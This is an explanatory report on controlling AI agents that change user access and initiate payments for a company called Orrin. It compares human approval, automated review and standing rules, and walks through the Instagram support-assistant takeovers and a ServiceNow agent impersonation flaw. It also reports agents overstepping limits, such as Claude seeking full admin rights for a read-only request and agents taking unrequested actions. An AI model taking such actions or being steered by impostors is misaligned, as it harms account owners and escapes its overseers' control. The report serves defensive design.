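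Each participant used one of three designs. With per-action approval, the person decided on all 18 actions. With automated review, a model let eight actions run and sent ten to the person. With standing rules, the person chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| Design | People | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent per person |
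|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automated review | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including setup |

In Yan's adjusted estimate, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between standing rules and automated review was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

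The rules failed mainly because they left most decisions to the user, case by case. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under standing rules, the user had approved 133 when the assistant asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. For private information, every action in the script was overreach, so "never" would have blocked only overreach, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

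People with standing rules also approved more of the overreach actions that reached them, 66.8% compared with 40.3% under per-action approval. Perhaps, having just written rules, they assumed that whatever got through had already passed some test. Yan's data can't show whether this is true, because this group saw only the actions that their own "ask" rules sent to them. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so feeling in control didn't indicate better protection.

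The study used a script with no real money or messages, and a session took about eleven minutes. Yan added participants to the standing-rules group after the random assignment had finished. Among the people recruited before that, the gap between the standing-rules and per-action approval groups was slightly larger, at 25.0 points, so the late additions don't explain the result.

Orrin's tier 3 corresponds to "ask" and its tier 4 to "never". Tier 3 provides protection only if the approver refuses the actions that should be refused, so it is a less cautious compromise than it seems when the company can't decide between the two tiers.

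### Why the two studies rank people and software differently

In Anthropic's experiment, automated review stopped over six times as many dangerous commands as people did. In Yan's study, the group with per-action approval blocked slightly more overreach than the group with automated review. The automated reviews did different jobs, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

Anthropic's reviewer could block a command, but Yan's reviewer model could only allow an action or pass it to the user. It passed all seven overreach actions to users, so the 53.9% in the table also measures people's decisions. If the model had blocked every action it passed to users, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 actions that the tasks required. Both groups of users made their own decisions on the same seven actions, so the six-point difference between the groups, one of 34 people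 and the other of 44, could easily be due to chance.

People refused 59.6% of the unwanted actions in Yan's study and 13.6% in Anthropic's, partly because Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, with the amount or recipient, while Anthropic's testers had to understand a command. More than a third of the prompts in Yan's study also involved an unwanted action, which would keep most people alert.

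The actions also differed. Nobody should approve a clearly destructive command, but a traveller may be happy for an assistant to phone the airport unasked to confirm a flight. Yan counted that call as overreach, and 30 of the 34 people with per-action approval let it go ahead. Yan's figures therefore include both people who didn't notice the overreach and people who didn't mind it.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) covers work closer to Orrin's. Eighty volunteers each reviewed 12 requests across email and calendars, cloud documents and procurement. Half of the requests broke a limit the user had set. In one, the user had allowed an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send a file it had built from raw invoice data. The request looked fine by itself because the recipient and the tool were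 both permitted.

| Study | Unwanted requests | Share that people refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session, among routine prompts | 13.6% |
| Yan, per-action approval | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, best display | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

The best display quoted the user's original limit and stated the combined effect of the earlier steps. But it also raised the median decision time from 16 seconds to 33, and the share of legitimate requests that people refused from 8.3% to 14.2%. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. A plain log with the same facts led to a refusal rate of 67.5%, and the difference between it and the best display may be due to chance.

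People refused far more often in the two studies where unwanted requests were common. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that frequency was the cause, but Hossain and colleagues warn that habituation becomes the main danger when violations are rare. Violations should be very rare at Orrin. If one payment in a thousand is harmful and the treasury clerk carefully reviews 24 a day, the clerk will see a harmful one about every 42 working days. None of these studies tested people under such conditions.

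### Whether people should stay in the process

Many security professionals regard human approval as a necessary safeguard. ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security managers, describes an emerging model in its conference report *RSA 2026 the agent revolution is already here*. Under this model, an agent must stop and obtain a person's cryptographic signature before any high-risk operation, such as a financial transfer or access to sensitive data. Security leaders at the Black Hat conference in August also called for human oversight of high-risk actions, according to IANS's *Black Hat* (2026).

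Detection rates aren't the only reason to hold this position. Colin may know that the pay run already has enough staff, which no system at Orrin records. Orrin can also hold him responsible for his decision, which it can't do with a model. But his signature proves only that he used his key, and the audit record looks the same whether or not he read the request.

Critics warn that approval can become a formality. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that having an overseer doesn't guarantee oversight. They say developers leave oversight to users but give them few means of doing it, and that long use of automation weakens the skills it requires. For example, a treasury clerk who hasn't matched an invoice by hand for a year may be worse at spotting a false one.

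Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to treat the overseer's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities. They do not conclude that companies should abandon human oversight. Others object to human oversight on grounds of scale. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) says companies will soon deploy agents by the thousands.

A third approach, used by Claude Code, puts automated review first and leaves people the remaining cases. When the reviewer blocks a call, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approval. This arrangement is weak because it leaves the most suspicious sessions to people, who reject few requests according to Anthropic's own figures.

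Automated review also makes mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls by Anthropic's staff, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to overwriting the project's history.

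*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automated reviewers in three products on AmPermBench, a set of software operations tasks. Each reviewer approved more than half of the actions that exceeded the user's authority, but far fewer when the request stated the limits of that authority. For payments, Orrin already takes such limits from the purchase order.

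Hossain and colleagues also built an automated monitor that, instead of using a language model to judge intent, tracks where the contents of each file came from and compares every risky action with the user's stated limits. In simulated attacks on one agent, blocking whatever the monitor flagged or couldn't assess cut the harmful runs from 52 of 120 to 6. The number of harmless tasks the agent completed fell only from 104 to 100. The researchers wrote the test cases themselves. The monitor also needs a full record of the agent's actions, and when part of that record was missing, the agent finished only 76.7% of its harmless tasks.

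Even Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems (the live systems a business depends on) themselves rather than leave everything to automated review. This advice is hard to reconcile with an experiment in which people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, unless careful review of a few important actions works much better than clicking through dozens of routine ones. That is plausible, and Orrin's tier 3 relies on the same assumption, but the experiment tested only the routine kind of approval, and nobody has shown how much better careful review is.

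This evidence supports putting automated checks in front of the approver, but it gives Orrin little reason to let them replace the approver in tier 3. Software that can refuse requests but not approve them can't let through anything that Colin would have stopped. However, he may look at requests less closely if he knows that each one has already passed a check.

### What carries over to access and payments

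The effect of long queues probably carries over from programming to other approval work. It doesn't seem specific to programming, and staff in any finance department would recognise the deadlines that practitioners describe. Colin may see only a few access requests a month, so he should rarely tire of them, but the treasury clerk faces a queue every day and a longer one at the end of the month, when suppliers are pressing for payment.

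The detection rates carry over much less well. A command that wipes a disk looks dangerous whoever asks for it. "Add Hanna to Payroll-Admin until 31 January" may be harmless or harmful, depending on whether Hanna is really helping with the pay run and really sent the request. A $31,000 payment to Halden Bearings is fine if the bearings arrived, but someone may have falsified the delivery record. An automated reviewer that blocks 89% of clearly dangerous commands might miss nearly all harmful requests like these, because the text of the call contains nothing suspicious.

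Approvers could do better or worse than the testers did. Colin can ask Hanna's manager, and the clerk can phone the warehouse, whereas a tester had little to go on besides the prompt. But the harmful requests Orrin gets are rarer than those in the test and come from people who have worked to make them look ordinary, so Orrin should not treat 13.6% as the worst case.

Colin should also be readier to refuse than a programmer is. A programmer who refuses a command delays their own work, while Colin delays someone else's and loses little by asking a question. This advantage could disappear if the request comes from his own boss, or if Colin knows that a supplier will stop deliveries tomorrow unless it is paid.

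Automated review is more promising when comparing the request with the agent's intended action would reveal the mistake. Anthropic describes an incident in which one of its employees asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control, and the automated review stopped it. A single incident doesn't establish a success rate, but it shows that automated review can catch this kind of overreach. Ruth's request for the price lists could go wrong in the same way if the agent chose Pricing-Admin.

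These studies did not test several parts of Orrin's approval step. None measured payroll managers or treasury clerks at their own jobs, or two approvers who check different things. None tested whether a fresh sign-in before each decision makes people more attentive. Touching a security key might make Colin pause and read, or it might become part of the habit. Orrin therefore applies its permission limits even to calls that someone has approved. If the clerk approves a false invoice, the money can still go only to a bank account already on file in the finance system.

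## Worked example: changing user access

Orrin's service-desk agent gets many kinds of access request, from questions about group membership to requests for administrator roles. The table sorts seven of them into the four tiers.

| Action | Tier | Identity check | Permission limit | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up who is in a group | 1 | That day's sign-in | Only groups that the person may see | None |
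| Add someone to an ordinary group | 2 | Fresh sign-in by the requester | Listed groups only, with an end date, and only if the requester may ask for them | None; the group's owner gets a notice |
| Remove a leaver's access | 2 | Fresh sign-in by the manager, personnel staff or security team | Disable the account, never delete it, and only if the personnel system shows that the person has left | None; the manager and the security team get a notice |
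| Reset a password | 2 for most accounts, 3 for powerful ones | Fresh sign-in by the account's owner with a working key | The owner's account only; the owner types the new password on the sign-in page | None in tier 2; a named member of the service desk in tier 3 |
| Replace a lost second factor or recovery address | 3 | New identity proofing | The agent can open a case but has no tool that enrols a key or changes an address | A named member of the service desk |
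| Grant an administrator role | 3 | Hardware key for the requester and both approvers | A just-in-time credential for one person, one role and one end date | The role's owner and IT security |
| Change the agent's own rights | 4 | None unlocks it | The agent's credential lacks the permission | None unlocks it; a person makes the change directly |

An employee who still has a working key can add another without the agent. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require a sign-in at the level where the new key will be used or the highest level the account already has, whichever is lower. If an account has only a password, this rule lets a thief who knows the password enrol his own key. Orrin therefore enrols everyone's first key on the day they start work.

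The fifth row is an exception to Orrin's usual tier 3 sign-in because the requester has lost what they would sign in with. Ruth can do the new proofing on a video call if she is travelling, but Colin can't.

Some directories enforce part of the last row. Microsoft doesn't let customers assign its most powerful directory roles to agents, and it blocks permissions that would let an agent change every user, role or application, even if an administrator consents. A company that uses this directory will probably need a person or an ordinary program to grant administrator roles after the approval. But Orrin would refuse agents two of the roles that Microsoft allows: Exchange Administrator, which controls the company's email, and one whose holder approves requests by Microsoft's support staff to see customer data.

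People who manage agents also need watching. Microsoft created a role called Agent ID Administrator for managing agents. In April, The Hacker News (2026) reported a finding by the security company Silverfort that people with this role could take over programs' accounts unrelated to agents by making themselves owners and adding their own credentials. Microsoft has patched the flaw. Orrin treats any role that can change an agent's rights as an administrator role for the whole directory, and keeps both kinds of role out of the agent's reach.

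### What is peculiar to access

A password reset can do more damage than a new group membership. Ruth belongs to nine groups, and adding her to a tenth gives her access to one more set of files. Whoever receives a reset for her account gets the access of all nine groups, along with her mailbox, which other services use for their own password resets. Orrin therefore gives a reset the same tier as the most serious action the account can request or approve. Ruth's reset is in tier 2 and Colin's is in tier 3, although the agent makes the same call for both.

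A grant also outlasts the task. A payment happens once, but when Ruth joins Pricing-Read for a month, she stays in the group until something removes her, even though her token expired after five minutes. Suppose the agent makes ten temporary grants a week and each person needs access for 30 days. If no grant ever ends, Orrin has 520 of them after a year, of which people still need about 43. The policy decision point therefore rejects any grant without an end date. An ordinary program removes the person on the end date, because the agent could fail to do it, or text in an old ticket could lead it to delay.

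Some roles are dangerous only in combination. At Orrin, members of Supplier-Edit can create suppliers and change their bank details, and members of Payment-Release can release payments. Someone in both groups could invent a supplier and pay it. People usually end up in both groups by accident, when a purchasing clerk moves to treasury and asks for Payment-Release. The group's owner reasonably approves the request, and nobody thinks to remove the clerk from Supplier-Edit.

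Orrin keeps a list of forbidden pairs and checks it against the memberships the person would have after the change. The check has to include nested groups. It also has to include requests awaiting approval, because two requests made in the same minute could otherwise both pass. No approver can override the list. The clerk leaves the old group before joining the new one.

### Why removal can be quicker than granting

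Suppose someone reports that a thief has Ruth's laptop. If Orrin suspends her account for an hour and the report is false, it loses perhaps $60 of her work. If the report is true and Orrin does nothing, an hour of access might cost it $5,000. With *q* as the chance that the report is true, suspending her pays when:

*q × 5,000 > (1 − q) × 60*

On these invented figures, it pays whenever *q* is above 1.2%. For a request to grant access, the costs of the two mistakes are reversed. Refusing a genuine request costs $60 and granting a false one costs $5,000, so Orrin would need to be 98.8% sure that the request was genuine before granting it.

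NIST takes the same view of lost keys. Its guidelines say that failing to cancel a compromised key usually does more harm than cancelling a good one by mistake. A person who needs two factors to sign in can report a loss with just one, such as a password.

This is why the security team's one-hour suspensions need no approval. A longer removal needs either an approval or an entry in the personnel system showing that the person has left. That rule would have protected the two people on parental leave whose accounts the agent mistook for unused ones. The agent only disables accounts, so Orrin can restore one in minutes. A person deletes the files later.

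An attacker can abuse quick removal too. A false report about the treasury clerk on the last day of the month would cost far more than $60, and a series of false reports could lock out the whole security team. So after five suspensions in an hour, Ines has to approve any more. Some removals also increase risk. If the agent took Ines out of the group that receives security alerts, nobody would see the next alert, so Orrin puts both additions to that group and removals from it in tier 3.

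### A lost phone

On a Tuesday morning, Ruth leaves her bag on a train. The bag contains the recovery code she printed when she enrolled, as well as her phone and laptop, which hold the only copies of her passkey.

1. At 8:40 she borrows a colleague's computer and opens Orrin's help page, which works without a sign-in. She tells the agent what has happened. The agent has no token that names her, so the policy decision point lets it do only two things, open a recovery case and show her a link to the loss-report page.
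2. On that page, outside the chat, Ruth types her password. The sign-in service suspends her passkey and ends her open sessions, so whoever has the laptop can't use them. The password alone unlocks nothing else.
3. The sign-in service sends a notice to her phone and to the private email address that she confirmed when Orrin hired her. It includes a number to call if she didn't make the report.
4. At 9:05 Ruth goes to the service desk, where Mei compares her face with the photograph in her personnel record. Ruth's passport is at home, but NIST lets an organisation that kept a good enough copy of the original evidence repeat only the comparison.
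5. Mei signs in with her own hardware key and approves one action, that this employee may enrol one new key. The approval expires after ten minutes, which is NIST's limit for the codes that link a new device to an account.
6. Ruth enrols a replacement phone and signs in with it to check that it works. She chooses a new password. The sign-in service cancels the old passkey and sends a second notice.
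7. The sign-in service reports the successful sign-in to the ticket system, and the agent closes the ticket at 9:25. Until the next morning, Ruth's account can't request or approve anything in tier 3.

Ruth lost 45 minutes, and Mei spent about ten. An agent that simply sent a reset link would have finished in under a minute.

#### The same message from an impostor

Now suppose Ruth still has her bag, and the message comes from a stranger who has bought her password and knows her manager's name. The agent opens a case for him and shows him the same link. Arguing with the agent won't help him, because it has no tool that can grant his request.

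The stranger types Ruth's password on the loss-report page, and the sign-in service suspends her passkey. Her sessions end in the middle of a customer call. This is a drawback of making loss reports easy, since anyone with her password can lock her out. But the stranger still has no access, and Ruth has a notice on her phone with a number to call.

Next he asks the sign-in service to send a recovery code to a new email address. The service sends codes only to addresses that Ruth has already confirmed, so the request fails. NIST also requires a confirmation code before an organisation accepts a new recovery address, but that code proves only that he can read mail at the address, not that the account is his. Orrin therefore accepts a new address only from someone who has signed in or passed proofing.

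Then he says that he is travelling and asks for a video call, which is his best chance. An advisory from the FBI (2023) and its partners, updated in July 2025, describes criminals who posed as employees and persuaded help desks to reset passwords and move the second factor to a device the criminals controlled. Before the video call, Mei rings the phone he says he lost. If Ruth answers, the story is false. If nobody answers, Mei has learned nothing, because a phone lost on a train would go unanswered too. She then calls Ruth's manager on the number in Orrin's directory and asks whether Ruth is travelling.

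Here Ruth answers. Mei refuses the case, Ruth comes to the desk to get her passkey back and choose a new password, and Ines looks for other places where the thief may have tried the old one. The ticket closes as attempted fraud.

The design could still fail. If Ruth were on a flight and her manager guessed that she was travelling, a convincing fake video might get the stranger through. The stranger would then have Ruth's access until she landed and read the notice, though he couldn't make any tier 3 request for a day. Orrin could remove this risk by refusing all remote recoveries, but then a salesperson who lost a phone abroad couldn't work until she got home.

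### The Meta support assistant

Attackers used a simpler version of the impostor's trick on Instagram in the spring of 2026. In March, Meta (2026) had announced an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram that could reset passwords and update profile settings. Meta also began offering it to some people who couldn't log in.

In the hackers' own video, as Krebs on Security (2026) described it, the attacker connected through a server near the victim's home town, so that the location looked normal, and asked for a password reset. He then chose to chat with the assistant and told it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, which let him set a new password. In a message that 404 Media quotes, the attacker offers to send the code back, which would have proved only that he controlled the new address.

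In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta wrote that the AI tool had worked as intended, but that a bug in separate code had kept the system from checking whether the email address supplied by the requester matched the one on the account. When the address was unknown, the system sent it a reset link instead of rejecting the request.

If that is right, the fault was in ordinary software, though a model that refused suspicious requests more often might have stopped some attackers. This complicates the advice to keep identity checks out of the model. Orrin follows that advice, but it would be no safer than Instagram if its code skipped the comparison on one route to a reset.

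The filing in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach from 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later. It lists 20,225 people as affected, but the true number may be smaller. According to SecurityWeek, Meta counted people whose passwords had been reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication and whose accounts hackers had probably entered, and the genuine owners may have made some of those resets to get back in.

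Two-factor authentication protected the accounts that had it. An attacker could still reset the password, but couldn't log in without the second factor. The hackers also said their method failed on such accounts, and Krebs on Security judged that even a code sent by text message, the weakest second factor Instagram offers, would probably have stopped the attack.

Meta switched the tool off the day it found the problem, cancelled the outstanding reset links and made the affected users authenticate again. It promised to fix the check before relaunching the tool. More users reported takeovers on 2 June, according to a timeline by the NHI Management Group, which offers training in securing the identities of programs and agents. Meta maintained that it had already fixed the flaw.

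#### What each control would have done

The easiest remedy is a permission limit. If the reset tool accepts only an account name, and the sign-in service looks up the address, neither the attacker nor the model can supply a different one. Orrin's reset works this way. People who have lost access to their old email address then need another way to recover their accounts, which is presumably why Meta wanted an assistant that could help them.

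A better identity check, such as a recovery code saved earlier, would have covered those people. The location check was not a substitute, because anyone can rent a connection in another town.

Human approval would have helped less. Reviewing the 20,225 suspect resets alone would have taken almost 1,700 hours at five minutes each, and the reviewers would also have had to examine every genuine request. They would have helped somewhat if the screen had shown that the new address did not match the one on file, but a program that can display that mismatch can also refuse the request by itself. Human help was missing at a later stage, since victims told 404 Media that they could not escalate their problem to a person.

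#### What carries over to a company

Instagram is a consumer service with no personnel records, managers or service desk to consult about its users. A company has all of these and far fewer accounts, so it is practical for Mei to spend ten minutes. The company can also require a second factor from everyone, whereas Instagram made this optional.

Companies share this weakness in account recovery, and they are worse off in one respect because their help desks also replace lost second factors. In the attack that Meta described, the assistant could reset a password, but a second factor still protected the accounts that had one. The criminals in the FBI's advisory asked help desks to replace second factors. If Orrin's agent could both reset passwords and replace second factors, an impostor who fooled it would get past both protections. This is the main reason Orrin puts replacing a second factor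 in a higher tier than most password resets.

### A false name in the agent platform

The attackers on Instagram had to ask for an account, but a flaw in ServiceNow's platform could have let an attacker act as someone else from the start. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the flaw's public record, dated 12 January 2026, describes how a person who had not signed in could impersonate another user and do whatever that user was entitled to do. ServiceNow rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10.

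Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni, who found the flaw, told TechInformed that the connection between outside chat programs and ServiceNow's agents used the same secret for every customer. The platform then needed only an email address to link a conversation to an employee. In his demonstration, Costello used an agent to create a user with administrator rights.

On 30 October 2025, before it announced the flaw, ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts. The Hacker News (2026) reported in January that there was no evidence of anyone exploiting the flaw, so the case shows only a possible attack.

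The example also shows a limit of checking the requester's rights. This check stops Leo when he asks for Payroll-Admin under his own name, but if the platform misidentified him as Ines, the check would use her rights and the request would pass. Step-up authentication would stop him only if the policy decision point required signed proof from the sign-in service, because a platform that had misidentified him could also wrongly report that Ines had just signed in. Leo would also need two approvals for an administrator role. The role's owner would probably ask Ines about the request and learn that she hadn't made it.

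Costello also points out that the conversation logs did not show whether someone had faked the user's identity. He suggests comparing the network address of the request with the one the administrator normally uses, and looking for new accounts with outside email addresses. He advises companies to switch off agents they no longer use, because the damage from such a flaw grows with the number of powerful agents an attacker can reach.

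### The right person and the wrong role

An agent can also grant too much access when every name is correct. In the incident at Anthropic, Claude responded to a request for read-only billing access by seeking full control of the cloud account. No attacker was involved, and a stronger sign-in would not have prevented the error.

At Orrin, a fixed rule would be the first check against the same mistake. Its table of groups records whether each group lets members read, change or administer something. When an employee asks to see billing data, the agent opens a task of the type "join a group to read", and the policy decision point refuses any group that allows more than reading. If the agent chose the wrong type of task and asked for an administrator role, the call would wait in tier 3 for approval, and the approval page would show the employee's own words, "read-only", above a description of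 the role, which can change everything.

The rule works only if a suitable group exists. If the billing system had only an administrator role, neither the agent nor a human administrator could meet the request without granting too much access. Orrin would then have to create a read-only role or have someone in finance send the employee a report.

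## Worked example: initiating payments

Orrin can take an employee out of the wrong group itself, but once money has left its bank account, getting it back depends on other people. The accounts-payable agent therefore never sends money. It adds each supplier payment to a queue for the treasury clerk to release.

| Action | Tier | Identity check | Permission limit | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
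| Read an invoice and its purchase order | 1 | The accounts clerk's sign-in that day; the agent's own key | Read only | None |
| Draft a payment | 2 | As above | The draft stays outside the release queue | None; the accounts clerk gets a notice and completes or deletes the draft |
| Pay a known supplier up to $25,000 | 2 | As above | Supplier and amount must agree with the order; the money can go only to the account on file; running totals apply | None; the treasury clerk releases the day's payments as a batch |
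| Pay a known supplier more than $25,000 | 3 | Hardware key for the accounts clerk and the treasury clerk | As above, with a just-in-time credential for one payment | The treasury clerk checks the order and the delivery record; a second approver above $200,000 |
| Add a payee | 4 | None unlocks it | The agent's credential lacks the permission | None unlocks it; purchasing staff add the payee directly |
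| Change a supplier's bank details | 4 | None unlocks it | The agent's credential lacks the permission | None unlocks it; purchasing staff make the change directly |

The agent drafts the payment when an invoice fails a check, for instance because Halden Bearings has billed $33,000 against an order for $31,000. The accounts clerk resolves the difference, and the finished payment then goes into the tier for its amount.

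A known supplier is one that Orrin has already paid at the bank account now on file. The first payment to a new or changed account goes to tier 3 even if it is for $50.

### Why a changed account number is worse than a large payment

Suppose Orrin overpays Halden by $50,000. Halden is a real company that wants to keep its customer, and it invoices Orrin for about $20,000 a week. It can credit the overpayment against later invoices in less than three weeks.

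Suppose a thief gets someone at Orrin to replace Halden's account number with his own. Each weekly payment then goes to him. These payments have the right supplier, genuine orders and true delivery records, and each is small enough for tier 2. The rule that money can go only to the account on file now directs it to the thief. If Halden takes six weeks to complain, the thief will have $120,000, and Orrin will probably still owe Halden for the bearings.

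Adding a new payee is less dangerous at first, because an invented supplier has no orders to invoice against, and a fraudster would also need a purchase order and a delivery record. But companies pay some bills, such as lawyers' fees, without a purchase order, and for those a new payee is most of what a fraudster needs.

Both actions are in tier 4 because the agent could use them to disable the limit on where money goes. When someone emails that Halden has changed banks, the agent can only open a case for the purchasing department. Meanwhile, Orrin keeps paying the old account. If the email is false, that account is the right one, and if Halden has closed it, the bank will normally return the payment.

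### How fast the money becomes hard to recover

Until the treasury clerk releases a payment, anyone with the right permission can delete it. After that, Orrin's chances depend on how it paid.

| Method | When the payee has the money | What Orrin can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Card | Usually within a few days | Dispute the charge under the card network's rules, often for several months |
| US batch transfer (ACH) | The same day to two business days later | Reverse it within five banking days, but only for certain errors, such as a duplicate |
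| Wire transfer | Usually the same day | Ask the receiving bank to return it, which usually requires the recipient's consent |
| Instant transfer | Within seconds | Make the same request, with less time before the money moves on |

A payer with the right to recall money is still unlikely to get it back if the thief has emptied the account. The speed of a payment therefore matters, and the payment method affects an action's risk as much as the amount does. Orrin stores the method in the supplier's record, so neither the agent nor the text of an invoice can change a next-day transfer to an instant one.

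A slow payment helps only if somebody notices the problem in time. Orrin sends each supplier a payment notice on the day the money leaves, using the address already on file. If Halden reads it and reports within three days that nothing has arrived, the thief gets one $20,000 payment instead of six.

### Controls that finance departments already have

Finance departments developed controls against dishonest and careless staff long before they used AI agents. Most of these controls still work when an agent prepares the payment, but some need an extra rule.

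Separation of duties carries over most directly, since the agent prepares payments and a person releases them. But the agent acts for someone, who may also be able to release payments. If the accounts clerk covers for the treasury clerk in August, the accounts clerk could release a payment that they had asked the agent to prepare. The finance system would show two names, the agent's and the clerk's, but only one person would have been involved. Orrin's system therefore looks up the person in the token's `sub` field and blocks that person from releasing the payment.

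Companies can also divide the work among software agents. The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggests giving agents separate roles, such as "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them. At Orrin, one agent could read the invoices and another, which never sees a supplier's text, could prepare the payments. This would keep instructions hidden in an invoice away from the payment tool, but the first agent could still pass a false amount to the second.

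The usual defence against false bank details is a call-back, in which an employee telephones the supplier on a number the company already had. An employee who rings the number in the email announcing the change will reach the thief. A thief may also ask Orrin to update Halden's telephone number first and send the new bank details a month later. Orrin treats the telephone number as part of the bank details, so the agent can't edit it. For 90 days after a number changes, purchasing staff make any call-back to both the old number and the new one. They ask Halden's contact to read out the new account number instead of asking whether the one in the email is correct, because a busy person may just say yes.

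An agent with a synthetic voice could make these calls, but at Orrin a person makes them because the answer would otherwise be one more piece of outside text for a model to interpret.

#### A familiar face on a call

In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a request for confidential transfers that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer. The employee suspected fraud, but was reassured after joining a video call with what appeared to be the finance chief and several colleagues. Hong Kong police said the fraudsters had faked everyone else on the call. The employee made 15 transfers, worth about HK$200 million ($25.6 million) in total, to five bank accounts before checking with head office.

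The fraudsters had chosen the channel and supplied everything the employee saw on it. A call-back works better because the company chooses whom to call. On an incoming call, a face or voice can be faked from public recordings of the real person.

Stronger sign-ins would not have helped against the Arup fraud, which did not involve an agent, and they would not help against a similar fraud at Orrin. The deceived clerk would be a real employee who could sign in with a hardware key and sincerely ask the agent to pay. The request would fail because the five accounts aren't on file and have no purchase orders. The fraudsters would then have to persuade purchasing staff, who were not on the call, to add five payees.

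Orrin also has a better check than a telephone call for requests from its own managers. If the finance director wants an unusual payment, she signs in with her own key and enters the request herself. Suppliers have no accounts at Orrin, so it still needs call-backs for them.

### Limits and splitting

A limit on each payment gives little protection by itself because it does not cap the total. Suppose a smaller company lets its agent send payments of up to $5,000 without review. If a fraudster submits twenty invoices for $4,900 each and the agent pays them all, the company loses $98,000 without anyone reviewing a payment.

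A daily limit of $15,000 stops the fourth payment, because the first three come to $14,700 and the next would bring the total to $19,600. But the fraudster can still send three invoices a day and collect the full $98,000 by the seventh day. If the company adds a monthly limit of $50,000, the eleventh payment fails.

The fraudster's other option is to spread the payments across more payees. If the daily limit applies separately to each payee, seven payees can receive up to three payments each, and all twenty go through in one day. Under its rules for agents, Dakota, a payments vendor, requires a customer who adds a payee to an agent's list to also have a ceiling on the agent's total spending or number of payments. Otherwise, each added payee would increase the amount the agent could spend. Replacing a payee counts as adding one, because nothing has yet been spent against the new payee's limit.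 Customers can always remove a payee, because doing so can only reduce what the agent may spend.

The company also has to decide when a payment counts toward the total. If the total includes only money already sent, then on Monday an agent could schedule twenty payments for Friday, and each would pass because the total was still zero. Dakota counts a scheduled payment against the period when it is due. Orrin's policy decision point adds each payment to the totals before it allows the call, so two calls arriving together can't both use the last $5,000.

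Orrin already moves a supplier's payments to tier 3 once the day's total passes $25,000. A supplier could still collect $24,900 a day without reaching tier 3, or $498,000 in 20 working days. Purchase orders usually prevent this because the agent can't pay more than the unpaid amount on an order. But they wouldn't if Halden had a $900,000 order for a year's supply and an accomplice who recorded false deliveries. Orrin therefore adds a monthly threshold for each supplier, based on past months, and a daily threshold for all the agent's payments combined.

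The limit on the overall total is hard to set. On the last day of the month, forty suppliers are waiting to be paid, and a limit that suits an ordinary day would send most of their payments to a clerk who can review only 24 a day. Orrin therefore uses a higher limit for that day. A fraudster who knows this will choose the same day, but the other limits still apply.

### Dynamic linking in EU law

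Orrin's rule that an approval covers one exact call resembles an older rule in European banking, called dynamic linking. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a bank that authenticates a customer for an online payment must normally link that authentication to a specific amount and payee.

The bank shows the customer the amount and the payee. The customer then authenticates with two factors, which produces a code that is valid only for that payment. If anyone changes the amount or the payee afterwards, the bank must reject the code.

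If Orrin paid suppliers from a German bank, this would protect it even from an attacker who controlled its finance system. Suppose the treasury clerk authenticated a payment of $31,000 to Halden and the attacker then changed the payee. The bank would refuse the altered payment without relying on any of Orrin's own software.

Companies get less protection from the rule than consumers do. For a batch of payments, the code covers the total and the list of payees, but not the amount for each one. If a batch contains $20,000 for Halden and $2,000 for a cleaning firm, an attacker could swap the two amounts without changing the total or the list. Banks may also skip this authentication for companies that use dedicated corporate payment systems, if the national regulator is satisfied that those systems are as secure. So Orrin would still need its own record of every line the clerk released.

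Dynamic linking also doesn't check whether the clerk approved the right account. If a thief has already replaced Halden's account number, the clerk sees Halden's name and authenticates, which produces a valid code and sends the money to the thief.

The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation would help with this problem. According to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, it requires banks to compare the payee's name with the account number before more kinds of transfer, and links refunds to a failure to do so. The names would not match if a thief had opened the account in his own name, but they might if he had registered a company called Halden Bearing.

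The regulation was still not law in early November 2026. The Council, which represents the member states, released the agreed texts of the regulation and an accompanying directive on 23 April, according to Dudkowiak's *PSD3 and PSR* (2026). It adopted them on 29 October by 27 votes to 0, but Parliament still had to give them a second reading, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). The Italian news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported that the regulation's measures will take effect 18 to 21 months after publication. A company building controls now should therefore plan around PSD2.

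### Signed mandates for agents

Dynamic linking is designed for a person who is present to approve each payment. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, also covers purchases that an agent makes while its user is away. It relies on mandates, which are signed statements of what the agent may buy and how it may pay.

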